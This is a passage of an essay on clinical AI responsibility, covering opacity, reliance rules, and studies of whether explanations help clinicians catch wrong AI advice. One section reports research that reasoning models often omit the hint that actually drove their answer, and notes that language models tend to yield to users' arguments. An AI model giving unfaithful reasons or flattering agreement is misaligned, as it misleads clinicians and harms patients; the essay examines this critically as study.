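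The concession is sound when the question is what an image shows. Whether a wrist bone has a hairline crack does not depend on the patient's opinions, though it helps a radiologist to know where the wrist hurts and whether it has been broken before. The patient's values matter when somebody decides how suspicious a shadow must be before the patient has to come back for more tests. The calculation is the same as for chemotherapy, but *H* is now the fear and injury caused by investigating a harmless spot, and *B* is the benefit of catching a cancer early. Salloch and Eriksen suggest that patients as well as doctors could tell designers in radiology and pathology how they deal with uncertain results.

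A fixed cut-off matters more when patients would weigh the risks differently. With photographs of the retina, a needless referral takes an afternoon, and hardly anyone would risk their sight to avoid it, so a fixed cut-off does little harm. A spot on a lung scan may lead to a needle biopsy through the chest wall, and a frail man of eighty may see that differently from a woman of fifty. If the software returns only the word "suspicious", whoever set the cut-off has already decided for both patients how to weigh the risk of a biopsy against the risk of a missed cancer.

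## Can clinicians control a model whose reasoning they cannot inspect?

If a doctor sees only the word "suspicious" on a lung scan, the developer could supply the cut-off score behind it. The doctor would still not know why the software gave that spot a high score, and for many modern image-reading systems, not even the developer could explain that. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using a system to understand it and accept responsibility for what it does. Whether a clinician can be that person depends on what they have to understand about the system.

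### Mechanism, reliability and the individual output

Suppose a program labels photographs of moles as benign or malignant. Someone could understand its mechanism (how the network's weights turn pixels into a label), its reliability (how often it is right, for which patients and cameras, and where it tends to fail), or an individual output (why it called a particular mole benign).

People often know how reliable a model is, how it works, or why it gave a particular output without knowing the other two. A dermatologist may know from testing that a program misses one melanoma in twenty but have no idea how it works. An engineer may know the network's design and training procedure in detail and still be unable to explain a single label. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity, where experts cannot tell how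 the training data produced the model's weights, and inference opacity, where they cannot tell why the model gives a certain output for a certain input. Training opacity limits what anyone can know about the mechanism, but people can still measure a model's error rate under either kind of opacity.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy, users' lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of machine learning. NarxCare's overdose score comes from a standard formula, so doctors could see most of what is hidden if the company disclosed it. Disclosure would not help in the same way with a deep network, a model with many layers of adjustable weights, because nobody could follow the millions of numbers the company published.

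### Which of these does tracing require?

*Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision support, quotes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 account of meaningful human control, which requires someone to have "a proper moral understanding". In that account, understanding the system itself means understanding its capabilities and possible effects, that is, what it does. Someone who knows that a mole-screening program often misses pale melanomas, and that a missed melanoma can kill, understands both, even if they cannot interpret its weights.

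So the wording requires an understanding of the model's reliability, not its mechanism. Requiring an understanding of the mechanism would be odd, because a deep network's own engineers would then fail the condition and no such network could ever be under meaningful human control.

It is less clear how the wording applies to individual outputs, which it does not mention. A doctor who knows only that a program is right 95% of the time knows very little about how reliable it is for a particular patient. A doctor who also knows that it does badly on moles under thick hair can tell that it is less reliable for a patient with a hairy back. The most sensible reading is that people need to understand reliability in enough detail for the decisions they make. A regulator deciding whether to approve the program can use overall figures, but a clinician deciding whether to cut out a mole needs to recognise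 the cases where the program does badly.

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from medical ethics. It argues that doctors' freedom to decide is justified only because it serves patients. A doctor therefore has no right to ignore a tool that helps a patient more than the alternatives, but may have a duty to depart from its recommendation if there are arguments that it is wrong for this patient. The article says doctors need enough information about the tool and its outputs, the competence to use that information, and the freedom to deviate in justified cases. The freedom is of little use without the information, because a doctor who cannot find an argument against the output cannot justify departing from it.

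### The argument that opacity rules out responsible use

Some writers think clinicians need more than detailed knowledge of a model's reliability. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) argues that physicians should avoid any straightforward use of black-box AI, meaning AI whose workings they cannot inspect. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, raise two concerns. Patients have a right to an explanation before they consent to treatment, which doctors cannot give if nobody has one. Opaque systems also make it very difficult to judge risks in advance, or to prove afterwards whose mistake caused an injury.

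Medicine was already teamwork in which no one person followed everything. A surgeon, for example, relies on a pathologist's report without repeating the work. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a 2026 article by the bioethicist Aleksej Omeljančiuk and colleagues, accepts this but argues that opaque models are different. The surgeon can call the pathologist, ask what the slide showed, and object to the answer, whereas nobody on a team using an opaque model can reconstruct one of the main factors that determined the decision.

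### London's reply

According to *The Deception of Certainty*, the philosopher Alex John London replied to such arguments in 2019 that critics compare medical AI with an ideal that medicine itself does not meet. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the causes fairly completely, but doctors mostly can't give equivalent explanations. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing why it works. Experienced clinicians also make judgements about particular patients by associations that they cannot fully put into words, so their reasoning is partly opaque to others.

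*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* also counts paracetamol, laboratory tests and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) among everyday black boxes. It points to a double standard, since intensive-care doctors decide whom to admit partly by intuition and few people demand a full explanation of those decisions.

London goes further and argues that demanding explanations can harm patients. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because a plausible theory implied that this would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. London therefore considers it safer to trust a well-tested result, even an unexplained one, than a plausible theory that has not been tested. London calls a blanket preference for simple models over more accurate opaque ones a "lethal prejudice", and instead proposes an approach similar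 to drug regulation: test a system on a specific task, against the care patients would otherwise get, and restrict it to the tasks on which it has passed.

Critics of black-box models often cite a case in which researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The models learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, people would have died. London rightly replies that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. But the researchers found the problem because one of the models was simple enough to read, and they then suspected that the more accurate neural network had learned the same thing.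 Clinicians can use a model within known limits without being able to read it, but reading it can be the quickest way to discover those limits.

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* argues that London's phrase "lethal prejudice" may also describe a preference for the most accurate black box, if people misuse that model more often than a slightly less accurate one they can interpret. Patients benefit from a model only through what they and their doctors do with its output. Experiments are needed to settle whether people do misuse black boxes more often.

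### How good is the comparison with drugs?

London's comparison has become standard in the debate, and *Lost in digitalization* calls it the "proof is in the pudding" argument. Trials of drugs, like trials of AI, establish only an average effect, whereas a clinician has to decide about one person. A trial of lithium can show that more people improve with it than without it, but the psychiatrist still doesn't know whether the next patient will be one of them. If average results were never enough, clinicians would have to reject lithium as well as the mole program.

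Better objections concern what the psychiatrist can do about exceptions. The kidneys clear lithium from the body, so psychiatrists know that kidney disease, dehydration and certain other drugs can make an ordinary dose toxic. They understand in detail when lithium is reliable, even though they don't know the main mechanism by which it steadies mood. A mole program would need a similar list of patients for whom it is unsafe, and somebody would have to compile it.

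Psychiatrists also measure the lithium in a patient's blood, check after some weeks whether the patient is better, and can stop treatment if not. But when a program classifies a melanoma as harmless, the patient goes home, and the first sign of the error may be a cancer that has spread. Clinicians learn of false alarms through biopsies but get very little feedback on missed cancers.

Diagnostic programs also differ from drugs in that they can contradict a clinician's judgment. A psychiatrist who believes that a patient has bipolar disorder can prescribe lithium without conflict, but a diagnostic program can return the opposite of what the clinician concluded from the same evidence. The clinician must then decide which answer to believe about this patient, and the program's average benefit does not identify the cases in which it is wrong.

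Verdicchio and Perin instead distinguish black boxes from ordinary medical ignorance. They argue that a doctor can describe patchy evidence to a patient, including its gaps, whereas a black box replaces a step of the reasoning and leaves the doctor with nothing causal to describe. This seems less persuasive, because a doctor using a well-tested program can describe its error rates as honestly as a psychiatrist can describe the trials of lithium. The comparison with drugs fails mainly for tools whose developers have tested them only against labelled images, without finding out which patients they fail on or what happened to the patients afterwards. It largely holds for tools that have been tested as thoroughly as an established drug and whose exceptions clinicians can recognise.

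### Can reliability justify belief?

Durán and Jongsma support London's position with a theory of knowledge. They first argue against the usual remedy for opacity, a second program that explains the first, for example by producing a heat map of the parts of an image that mattered most. A user who trusts the heat map needs a reason to think it describes what the first program did. But the second program is also an algorithm, and usually just as hard to inspect, so the user has the same problem deciding whether to trust it.

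Durán and Jongsma propose computational reliabilism, which Durán developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain how the process works. We trust our eyesight in this way. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in believing a dose is right if the program is reliable.

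Durán and Jongsma give four indicators that an algorithm is reliable. Its developers have checked its results against known solutions and experimental data. Its results hold up under different modelling assumptions, so they are not an accident of how it was built. It has a history of successes and failures in use. Experts have assessed and approved it. Durán and Jongsma add transparency as a fifth indicator, which they call necessary but not sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with their main claim that reliabilism does not need transparency, and their theory would be more coherent if it treated transparency only as useful evidence.

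Their own example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer adviser, raises a difficulty. They observe that its reliability differed between the New York cancer centre that helped to train it and a hospital in Copenhagen, so it had no single level of reliability. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, because any result belongs to many processes at once, each with its own success rate. Suppose the mole program is right for 95% of all patients but for only 70% of those with tattooed skin. When it labels a mole on a tattooed arm, the relevant rate is 70%, and a doctor who knows only the 95% rate will overestimate how far the label can be trusted. Reliabilism can therefore justify trust in an opaque output only if somebody has measured reliability for the patient's group and the clinician knows the result.

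Durán and Jongsma do not think justified belief is enough to act on. Suppose a program warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. For safety, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the warning, but they must still decide whether to treat the baby before symptoms appear.

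They also reject the claim that doctors cannot be responsible for results they cannot explain. Most doctors who use MRI could not fully explain the physics, yet we hold them responsible for how they use the scanner. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because those doctors know what a scan looks like when the patient has moved. That sort of knowledge makes it reasonable to hold them responsible, and few people have anything like it for a deep network, whose wrong answers can look exactly like its right ones.

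### Disagreeing with a system that gives no reasons

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, examine what happens when a hospital uses AI in place of a colleague's second opinion. When two doctors of equal standing disagree, which philosophers call a peer disagreement, each has a reason to be less confident. They settle the matter by exchanging reasons. If they disagree about a mole, for example, one might point to its irregular border and the other to an old photograph in which it looked the same, and then one of them changes their mind or they order another test.

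A clinician who disagrees with a typical diagnostic program cannot discuss the reasons for its diagnosis with it. Mentioning further evidence, such as an old photograph, does not change the output. The clinician could adjust the program's settings until the answer changed, but would only be getting their own opinion back. Explanation software does not help much, in Kempt and Nagel's view, because the clinician has to supply the assumptions that turn highlighted features into reasons. The clinician must therefore either adopt a diagnosis they cannot confirm or reject it without being able to show what was wrong with it. Kempt and Nagel conclude that the burden of proof moves to the clinician, who is also the only one anybody can hold responsible.

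Braun and colleagues argued that no such shift occurs, because diagnosis always involves weighing uncertain evidence and the program's output is one more item to weigh. Kempt and Nagel reply that the same would then be true of a human second opinion, but medicine does not treat a colleague's diagnosis as just another test result.

A program's good track record is relevant to a particular disagreement with a doctor, though Kempt and Nagel also hold that it is too general to apply. Suppose a doctor and a program each assess the same 1,000 moles. The doctor judges 80% correctly and the program 90%, and their errors are independent. They agree correctly on 720 moles and wrongly on 20. They conflict on the remaining 260, where the program is right in 180 cases and the doctor in 80. A doctor with nothing else to go on should therefore accept the program's answer in each conflict, knowing that it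 will be wrong in 80 of the 260.

Now suppose tests have shown the program to be weak on moles under thick hair. Thick hair appears in 24 of the 80 conflicts in which the program is wrong, and in 9 of the 180 in which it is right. A doctor who overrides the program in these 33 cases will be right in 24, 15 more than by deferring. The doctor still does not know why the program gave any of its answers, but knowing in detail where it fails has provided some of the help in resolving conflicts that Kempt and Nagel think only reasons can provide.

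But in the other 56 conflicts in which the doctor was right, there was no visible sign of trouble, and the doctor had no justification for an override. The deferential radiologist who missed the tumour may have been in this position. The numbers are also more favourable than they would be in practice, because doctors and programs tend to struggle with the same ambiguous moles, so they would share more errors and disagree less often when it mattered.

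Kempt and Nagel propose a practical solution, the rule of disagreement. If the program contradicts the doctor's diagnosis, the doctor must consult another human doctor, but if it agrees, no second opinion is needed. This saves a great deal of expert time, and any diagnosis that goes against the program has had a second doctor's attention. To defend the rule, they imagine a colleague who gives a contrary second opinion and dies before anyone can discuss it. They think the first doctor would be wrong to simply adopt that diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

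The verdict is debatable, because if the colleague had been right far more often than the first doctor, most patients would want the doctor to act on the note. The rule also does nothing about false confirmation, in which wrong AI advice reinforces a clinician's own wrong judgement. In the example, the doctor and the AI both got 20 moles wrong, and under the rule the doctor would stop looking at them.

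### When may a clinician simply rely on the output?

Checking everything would defeat the purpose of the software. Verdicchio and Perin look for a standard of care in what they call the principle of confidence. Under this principle, drivers may assume that others will stop at a red light, and surgeons may assume that the anaesthetist is doing the job properly, without constantly checking. When there are clear signs that the other person is failing, they can no longer rely on that assumption and have a duty to act.

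Applied to clinical AI, the principle lets a doctor rely on a certified system without being at fault when it turns out to be wrong. However, the doctor has a duty to contradict the system when someone uses it for a purpose outside its certification, when the doctor has concrete and serious doubts about its reliability, or when its outputs start to look very different from those the doctor is used to. In the last case, the doctor should check the machine and perhaps call in its designers. Since reliance is the normal case, Verdicchio and Perin think the burden of proof does not move to the clinician in the way Kempt and Nagel fear.

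They recognise that this has a weakness, because a doctor who is permitted to rely on the system may not examine an output and so may not notice that something is wrong with it. They therefore make the permission depend on what the doctor can see. One of their examples is a program that measures features of the corpus callosum, the band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, such as its area, perimeter and thickness. It compares the patient with people whom doctors have already classified as healthy or not, and calculates how far the measurements would have to change for the patient to count as healthy. This isn't a medical explanation, but a neurologist can check whether the measurements look right. Their contrasting example is a deep network that learned to grade breast density from radiologists' labels, without anyone specifying which features to look for.

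Verdicchio and Perin consider it imprudent to rely on systems like the second. They say doctors should make their diagnosis independently of the system, whether or not it shows visible signs of malfunction. This is the strictest position here short of refusing to use such systems, and it keeps the doctor's judgement intact. It also gives up much of the benefit, because a doctor who makes every diagnosis unaided saves no time and still has to decide what to do when the program's answer differs.

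It also assumes that doctors will remain able to make the diagnosis themselves. In *Responsibility Beyond the Black Box*, Große (2026), writing as a medical student, recalls a cardiologist saying that Große's generation might be among the last to learn properly how to listen to a heart with a stethoscope, because AI would take over the task.

### Duties that are older than the software

The positions so far assume that we know what doctors are responsible for, and ask whether opacity prevents that responsibility. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, thinks the disagreement is really about this assumption. The philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes three ways of being responsible. An action is attributable to us when it reflects our character and opens us to praise or blame. We are answerable for it when others can expect us to explain why we did it. We are accountable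 when it breaks a norm that defines a relationship, such as the one between doctor and patient, so that others may demand an explanation or impose a penalty.

People can be answerable for a harm without being blameworthy. According to Maximilian Kiener, we are answerable for a harm if we caused it and had an obligation to prevent it. Giubilini uses two cases that Kiener discusses. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an explanation and an apology, because drivers have an obligation not to hit people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected behind it owes no explanation, because they had no obligation to guard against breaking vases.

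Doctors had an obligation to prevent harm to their patients before diagnostic software existed, so a doctor who relies on an opaque program that misses a skin cancer is answerable for the result, like the lorry driver. The doctor may have a good answer, for example that the program was more accurate than they were. If this is the responsibility we mean, opacity does not create a gap. Those who still see a gap must think that doctors owe patients more than the most accurate method available, and Giubilini asks them to say what. It might be a guaranteed minimum level of accuracy, or more time and money spent on each diagnosis, which would make it partly a duty of health systems.

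Giubilini does not decide whether a gap exists, and the argument doesn't remove the need to understand the system. If a patient asks, "Why did you miss my cancer?", the doctor could reply that the program misses about one melanoma in twenty, that this is fewer than dermatologists miss, and that nothing about this mole suggested the program would miss it. Doctors give much the same answer when a blood test has missed a disease. But it is a real answer only if the doctor knew the figure beforehand, knew which signs to look for, and looked. A doctor who can say only that the hospital bought the program has no real answer. This supports the reading of tracing on which reliability is what matters, since the doctor's answer consists of knowledge about the program's reliability.

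### What to know about each kind of tool

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* comes closest to listing what a clinician should know. It argues that a tool's greater accuracy obliges clinicians to consult it but not to defer to it, because a tool that improves results across a population may still not suit the patient at hand. The knowledge clinicians need to judge whether a tool suits a patient varies with the type of tool.

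For image analysis, where models are often least transparent, clinicians need to know at least how the tool performed in testing, how it is known to fail, and the social and demographic make-up of the people in its training images. A dermatologist could then see that a program trained mostly on pale skin is a poor guide for a patient with dark skin.

Clinicians who use tools that estimate risk or recommend treatment should know which variables the tool estimates, what assumptions it makes, and whether a figure describes a population or has been fitted to the individual. The article gives the example of a predicted reduction in risk that assumes the patient takes the treatment exactly as prescribed. If a tool predicts that a daily pill will halve a patient's risk of stroke, and she tells her doctor that she forgets it every other day, the doctor needs to know about this assumption to see that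 the prediction doesn't apply to her.

Clinicians who use generative tools to write notes and summaries need to know what the tool may have left out or reworded. A summary might say that a patient reported chest pain but omit that it came on when he climbed the stairs. Every word would be true, but a cardiologist would be missing the most useful fact. An average accuracy figure would not reveal this omission, so someone who heard the patient has to read the note.

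The article also recommends that tools indicate their confidence wherever possible. This helps only if the stated confidence matches how often the tool is right. In the missed-tumour case, the system labelled the tumour benign with high confidence, which made deferring to it seem more reasonable.

The list is modest enough that a clinician could learn it for a few tools without any mathematics. This is harder for a general practitioner who uses a dozen tools that change with every update. Clinicians also cannot find out most of this themselves, so they depend on developers to measure it and on hospitals to pass it on.

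### When the software gives reasons in words

Much of this argument seems not to apply to language models. If a clinician asks one why it suspects a blood clot in the lung, it will cite the patient's recent flight, swollen calf and fast pulse. If the clinician replies that the calf has been swollen for years, the model may revise its answer. Kempt and Nagel's complaint that a clinician's reasons make no difference to a program does not hold in this case.

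The reasons a model states may not be the ones that produced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the remaining cases, the models gave other reasons for the answer. Explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail did not show that an explanation was complete.

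Both models are now old, and the questions came from general and scientific tests, so the percentages do not carry over to the assistants that hospitals use today. But a very similar problem can arise in medicine. A referral letter often contains a guess, such as "probably anxiety". If the guess moves the model towards anxiety, and the model then cites the patient's age and normal heart tracing to justify that diagnosis, a clinician who checks the age and the tracing will find both correct and will not learn that the diagnosis came from the letter.

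London's defenders can reply that a doctor influenced by the same letter might also cite the heart tracing, quite sincerely. A reason can also be good whatever its origin. If the model points out that two of the patient's drugs interact dangerously, the clinician can look this up without knowing how the model arrived at it. Stated reasons are therefore more useful as claims for the clinician to check than as evidence that the model has considered everything relevant.

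That also limits how far a conversation with a language model can serve as peer disagreement. When a colleague gives way, it is usually because the doctor's argument was good, so the doctor can be more confident. Language models tend to side with the user, so a model may give way to a bad argument as readily as to a good one, and its agreement then gives the doctor no further reason for confidence. Clinicians can guard against some of this by asking before they reveal their own opinion, and by asking again with the referrer's guess removed. If the diagnosis changes, they have evidence of an influence that the model's explanation did not mention, but they can test only for influences they already suspect.

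## Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong AI advice?

Even an incomplete explanation might expose a mistake. Suppose a program reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray and marks the part of the image that most affected its answer. If the mark covers the collarbones instead of the lungs, the doctor has good reason to distrust the answer, even without knowing anything about the network's weights. A general error rate would not give the doctor this information about a particular answer.

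American regulators have relied on the hope that explanations help clinicians catch wrong AI advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes guidance in which the Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Researchers can give clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong to test whether those who review the logic notice the errors.

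### Types of explanation

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of these studies, 37 used heat maps or similar ways of scoring parts of the input. Some heat maps colour each area of an image by how sensitive the output is to it. Others are made by covering one area at a time and recording how the output changes.

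A feature list shows how much each item in a patient's record contributed to the AI's advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, for example, describes a system that gives such a list with each insulin dose it recommends. A confidence figure, such as 85 out of 100, shows how strongly the model favours its answer but not why.

Language models can also produce explanations in forms that doctors use with one another. One is a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could account for the patient's condition, often with a short justification for each. Another is step-by-step reasoning, which computer scientists call chain of thought, from the findings to a single diagnosis. Some systems cite guidelines and papers, or show similar images from their training data.

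Clinicians tend to like explanations. One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* valued heat maps "because I can see what it saw". In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust directly found that explanations increased it.

An explanation can improve clinicians' accuracy by making them trust an AI more, without helping them catch its errors. Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about 100 patients, and the program is right about 90 of them. If an explanation makes the doctor ten percentage points more likely to accept the program's answer, whether it is right or wrong, the doctor will accept nine more right answers and one more wrong one. The doctor gets eight more patients right but is no better at recognising bad advice. Experiments therefore have to report separately what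 clinicians did when the AI was wrong.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists the same 20 real cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis rather than choosing from a list. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from a 2024 version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, with its mistakes left in. The researchers randomly assigned the format in which each radiologist saw the advice.

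| What the radiologists saw | Number of radiologists | Model's own accuracy | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the top diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% |
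| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column cover wrong diagnoses, whether their explanations were correct or incorrect. For the list, agreement means giving its top diagnosis.

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who read the model's step-by-step reasoning agreed with 30.4% of its wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, and it did help compared with the ranked list. The reasoning seems to have done no harm when the model was wrong, but there is little sign that it exposed mistakes.

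The model's accuracy accounts for part of the gain. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Each case is worth five percentage points, so the extra right answer could explain up to five of the 7.2 points between these two groups of radiologists. The remainder is small compared with the statistical uncertainty in the 7.2-point difference, which ranged from 0.3 to 14.2. When the model gave a ranked list, its top diagnosis was right in only 13 cases, so its lower accuracy could explain the whole gap between the list and the reasoning.

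Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better explanations from the effect of better advice. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better. They also compared the groups only on cases where the model had done equally well or badly in every format. In those cases, the radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the reasoning made no significant difference. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI advice mattered most. That is fair, but the two effects can't be separated in those cases.

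The experiment therefore supports giving doctors step-by-step reasoning, partly because producing it makes some models more accurate. It is much weaker evidence that doctors can use the reasoning to supervise the model. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a list of diagnoses does less harm if the first one is nearly always right.

### Lists and citations

The result for the ranked list is surprising because doctors learn to write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. In three of the seven cases where the model's top diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see five named diseases stop thinking of others, but that can't be the whole explanation if many doctors also passed over the correct diagnosis in second place. Doctors may also trust the top diagnosis because a ranking looks like the result of a careful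 comparison.

Showing several options had a similar effect on treatment decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases. Always following the AI's top recommendation in these cases would have led to the best treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw only that recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those who saw two or three options to consider and 47.1% for those without AI. Neither format was significantly better than no AI, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

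Physicians who saw the simplest format, a single recommendation, handled bad advice best, which suggests that doctors may sometimes reason better with less to read. When the recommendation was bad, they often moved to a neighbouring treatment, such as a little more fluid or a lower dose of a drug to raise blood pressure. Physicians given a list chose from it about as readily when it was bad as when it was good. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them reconsider the patient, and most of these had seen the single recommendation. One "felt like someone else was watching over me".

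Citations look like a better kind of explanation, because a doctor can open the source and check it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the model's answer. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Apparent support also raised the rate at which physicians accepted correct advice from 34.0% to 76.9%.

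Relying on the citations was sensible on average. In cases where either the physician or the model was right, but not both, and the physician saw a supporting source, the model was right in 121 of 144. But in these cases physicians gave up a correct answer almost as often (65%) as they accepted the model's answer in place of a wrong one (77%). The numbers are small, and physicians who already leaned towards the model's answer may have judged its sources more favourably. Still, a citation seems most misleading when it looks relevant but the answer is wrong, and a busy doctor is unlikely to notice that combination.

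### The biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) put heat maps to a harder test. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients unaided and six with AI, and the researchers had deliberately biased the AI model for three of those six. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

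Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The data are compatible with heat maps having raised accuracy with the biased models by as much as seven points or lowered it by almost three.

According to the University of Michigan's account, the maps did highlight features such as low bone density, which reveals age and has no bearing on pneumonia. This is almost the same as the collarbone example, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who does not know that models can learn to use a patient's age as a shortcut may see coloured bones and think the map is merely imprecise.

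This experiment ran from April 2022 to January 2023, before the work on language models, and did not test explanations in words. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, used the same disease with 259 clinicians and showed them a score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis. Wrong scores again did harm, reducing the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62% to 50%, but the study did not test heat maps.

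The study instead tested withholding the program's wrong predictions from some clinicians and telling them that the program was deferring to them. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more patients without treatment they needed. The researchers identified the wrong predictions from the true diagnoses, which no hospital would have for a new patient.

Other recent studies mostly agree that explanations are an unreliable safeguard. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing an AI model's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations that compared parts of each image with earlier images reduced it to 14.3 days, though this further change could be due to chance. The explanations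 made participants slightly more confident, and some participants became less accurate. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but their reactions differed greatly. One went from agreeing with the model about half the time to agreeing almost always, while another began to disagree with it more.

Only six of the studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Both favourable studies used special designs, one adding deliberate friction to the advice and the other showing contrasting explanations side by side. The review also describes a live trial in an emergency department, where 45 physicians received accurate predictions with heat maps but did not change their diagnoses. Most of the review's 51 studies involved ten or fewer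 clinicians, so both favourable and unfavourable results call for caution. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another review, found 13 studies of explanations and performance, of which five reported improvement, six no effect and two harm.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations improved a combined measure of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, although greater acceptance alone can raise such a measure. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Expertise probably matters a good deal. The clinicians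 who saw the biased models were not radiologists, who might have found the highlighted bones more suspicious.

### Looking responsible without being in control

If a clinician follows the biased model and gives a patient the wrong treatment, the hospital can argue that the heat map was on the screen and anyone could have seen the problem. The explanation would then make the clinician easier to blame, even though it did not help them catch the error.

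Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations can shift responsibility in this way. They are thinking mainly of people subject to an algorithm's decisions, such as loan applicants. Developers provide explanations so that these people will understand the decisions, and so they appear to meet the tracing condition.

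Lima and colleagues say that this appearance of control is often false. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that heat maps show which parts of an image mattered but not what the model did with them. Some explanations also give people nothing they can act on, as when a bank tells an applicant without property that the loan required collateral. Designers decide what an explanation includes, and they benefit if the people who receive it seem to have been in control.

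Lima and colleagues mention the users of algorithms only briefly, but their points apply well to clinicians. Users have power over the people whose cases they handle but depend on the designers, and because they are close to the harm, they may take on responsibility that belongs to the designers.

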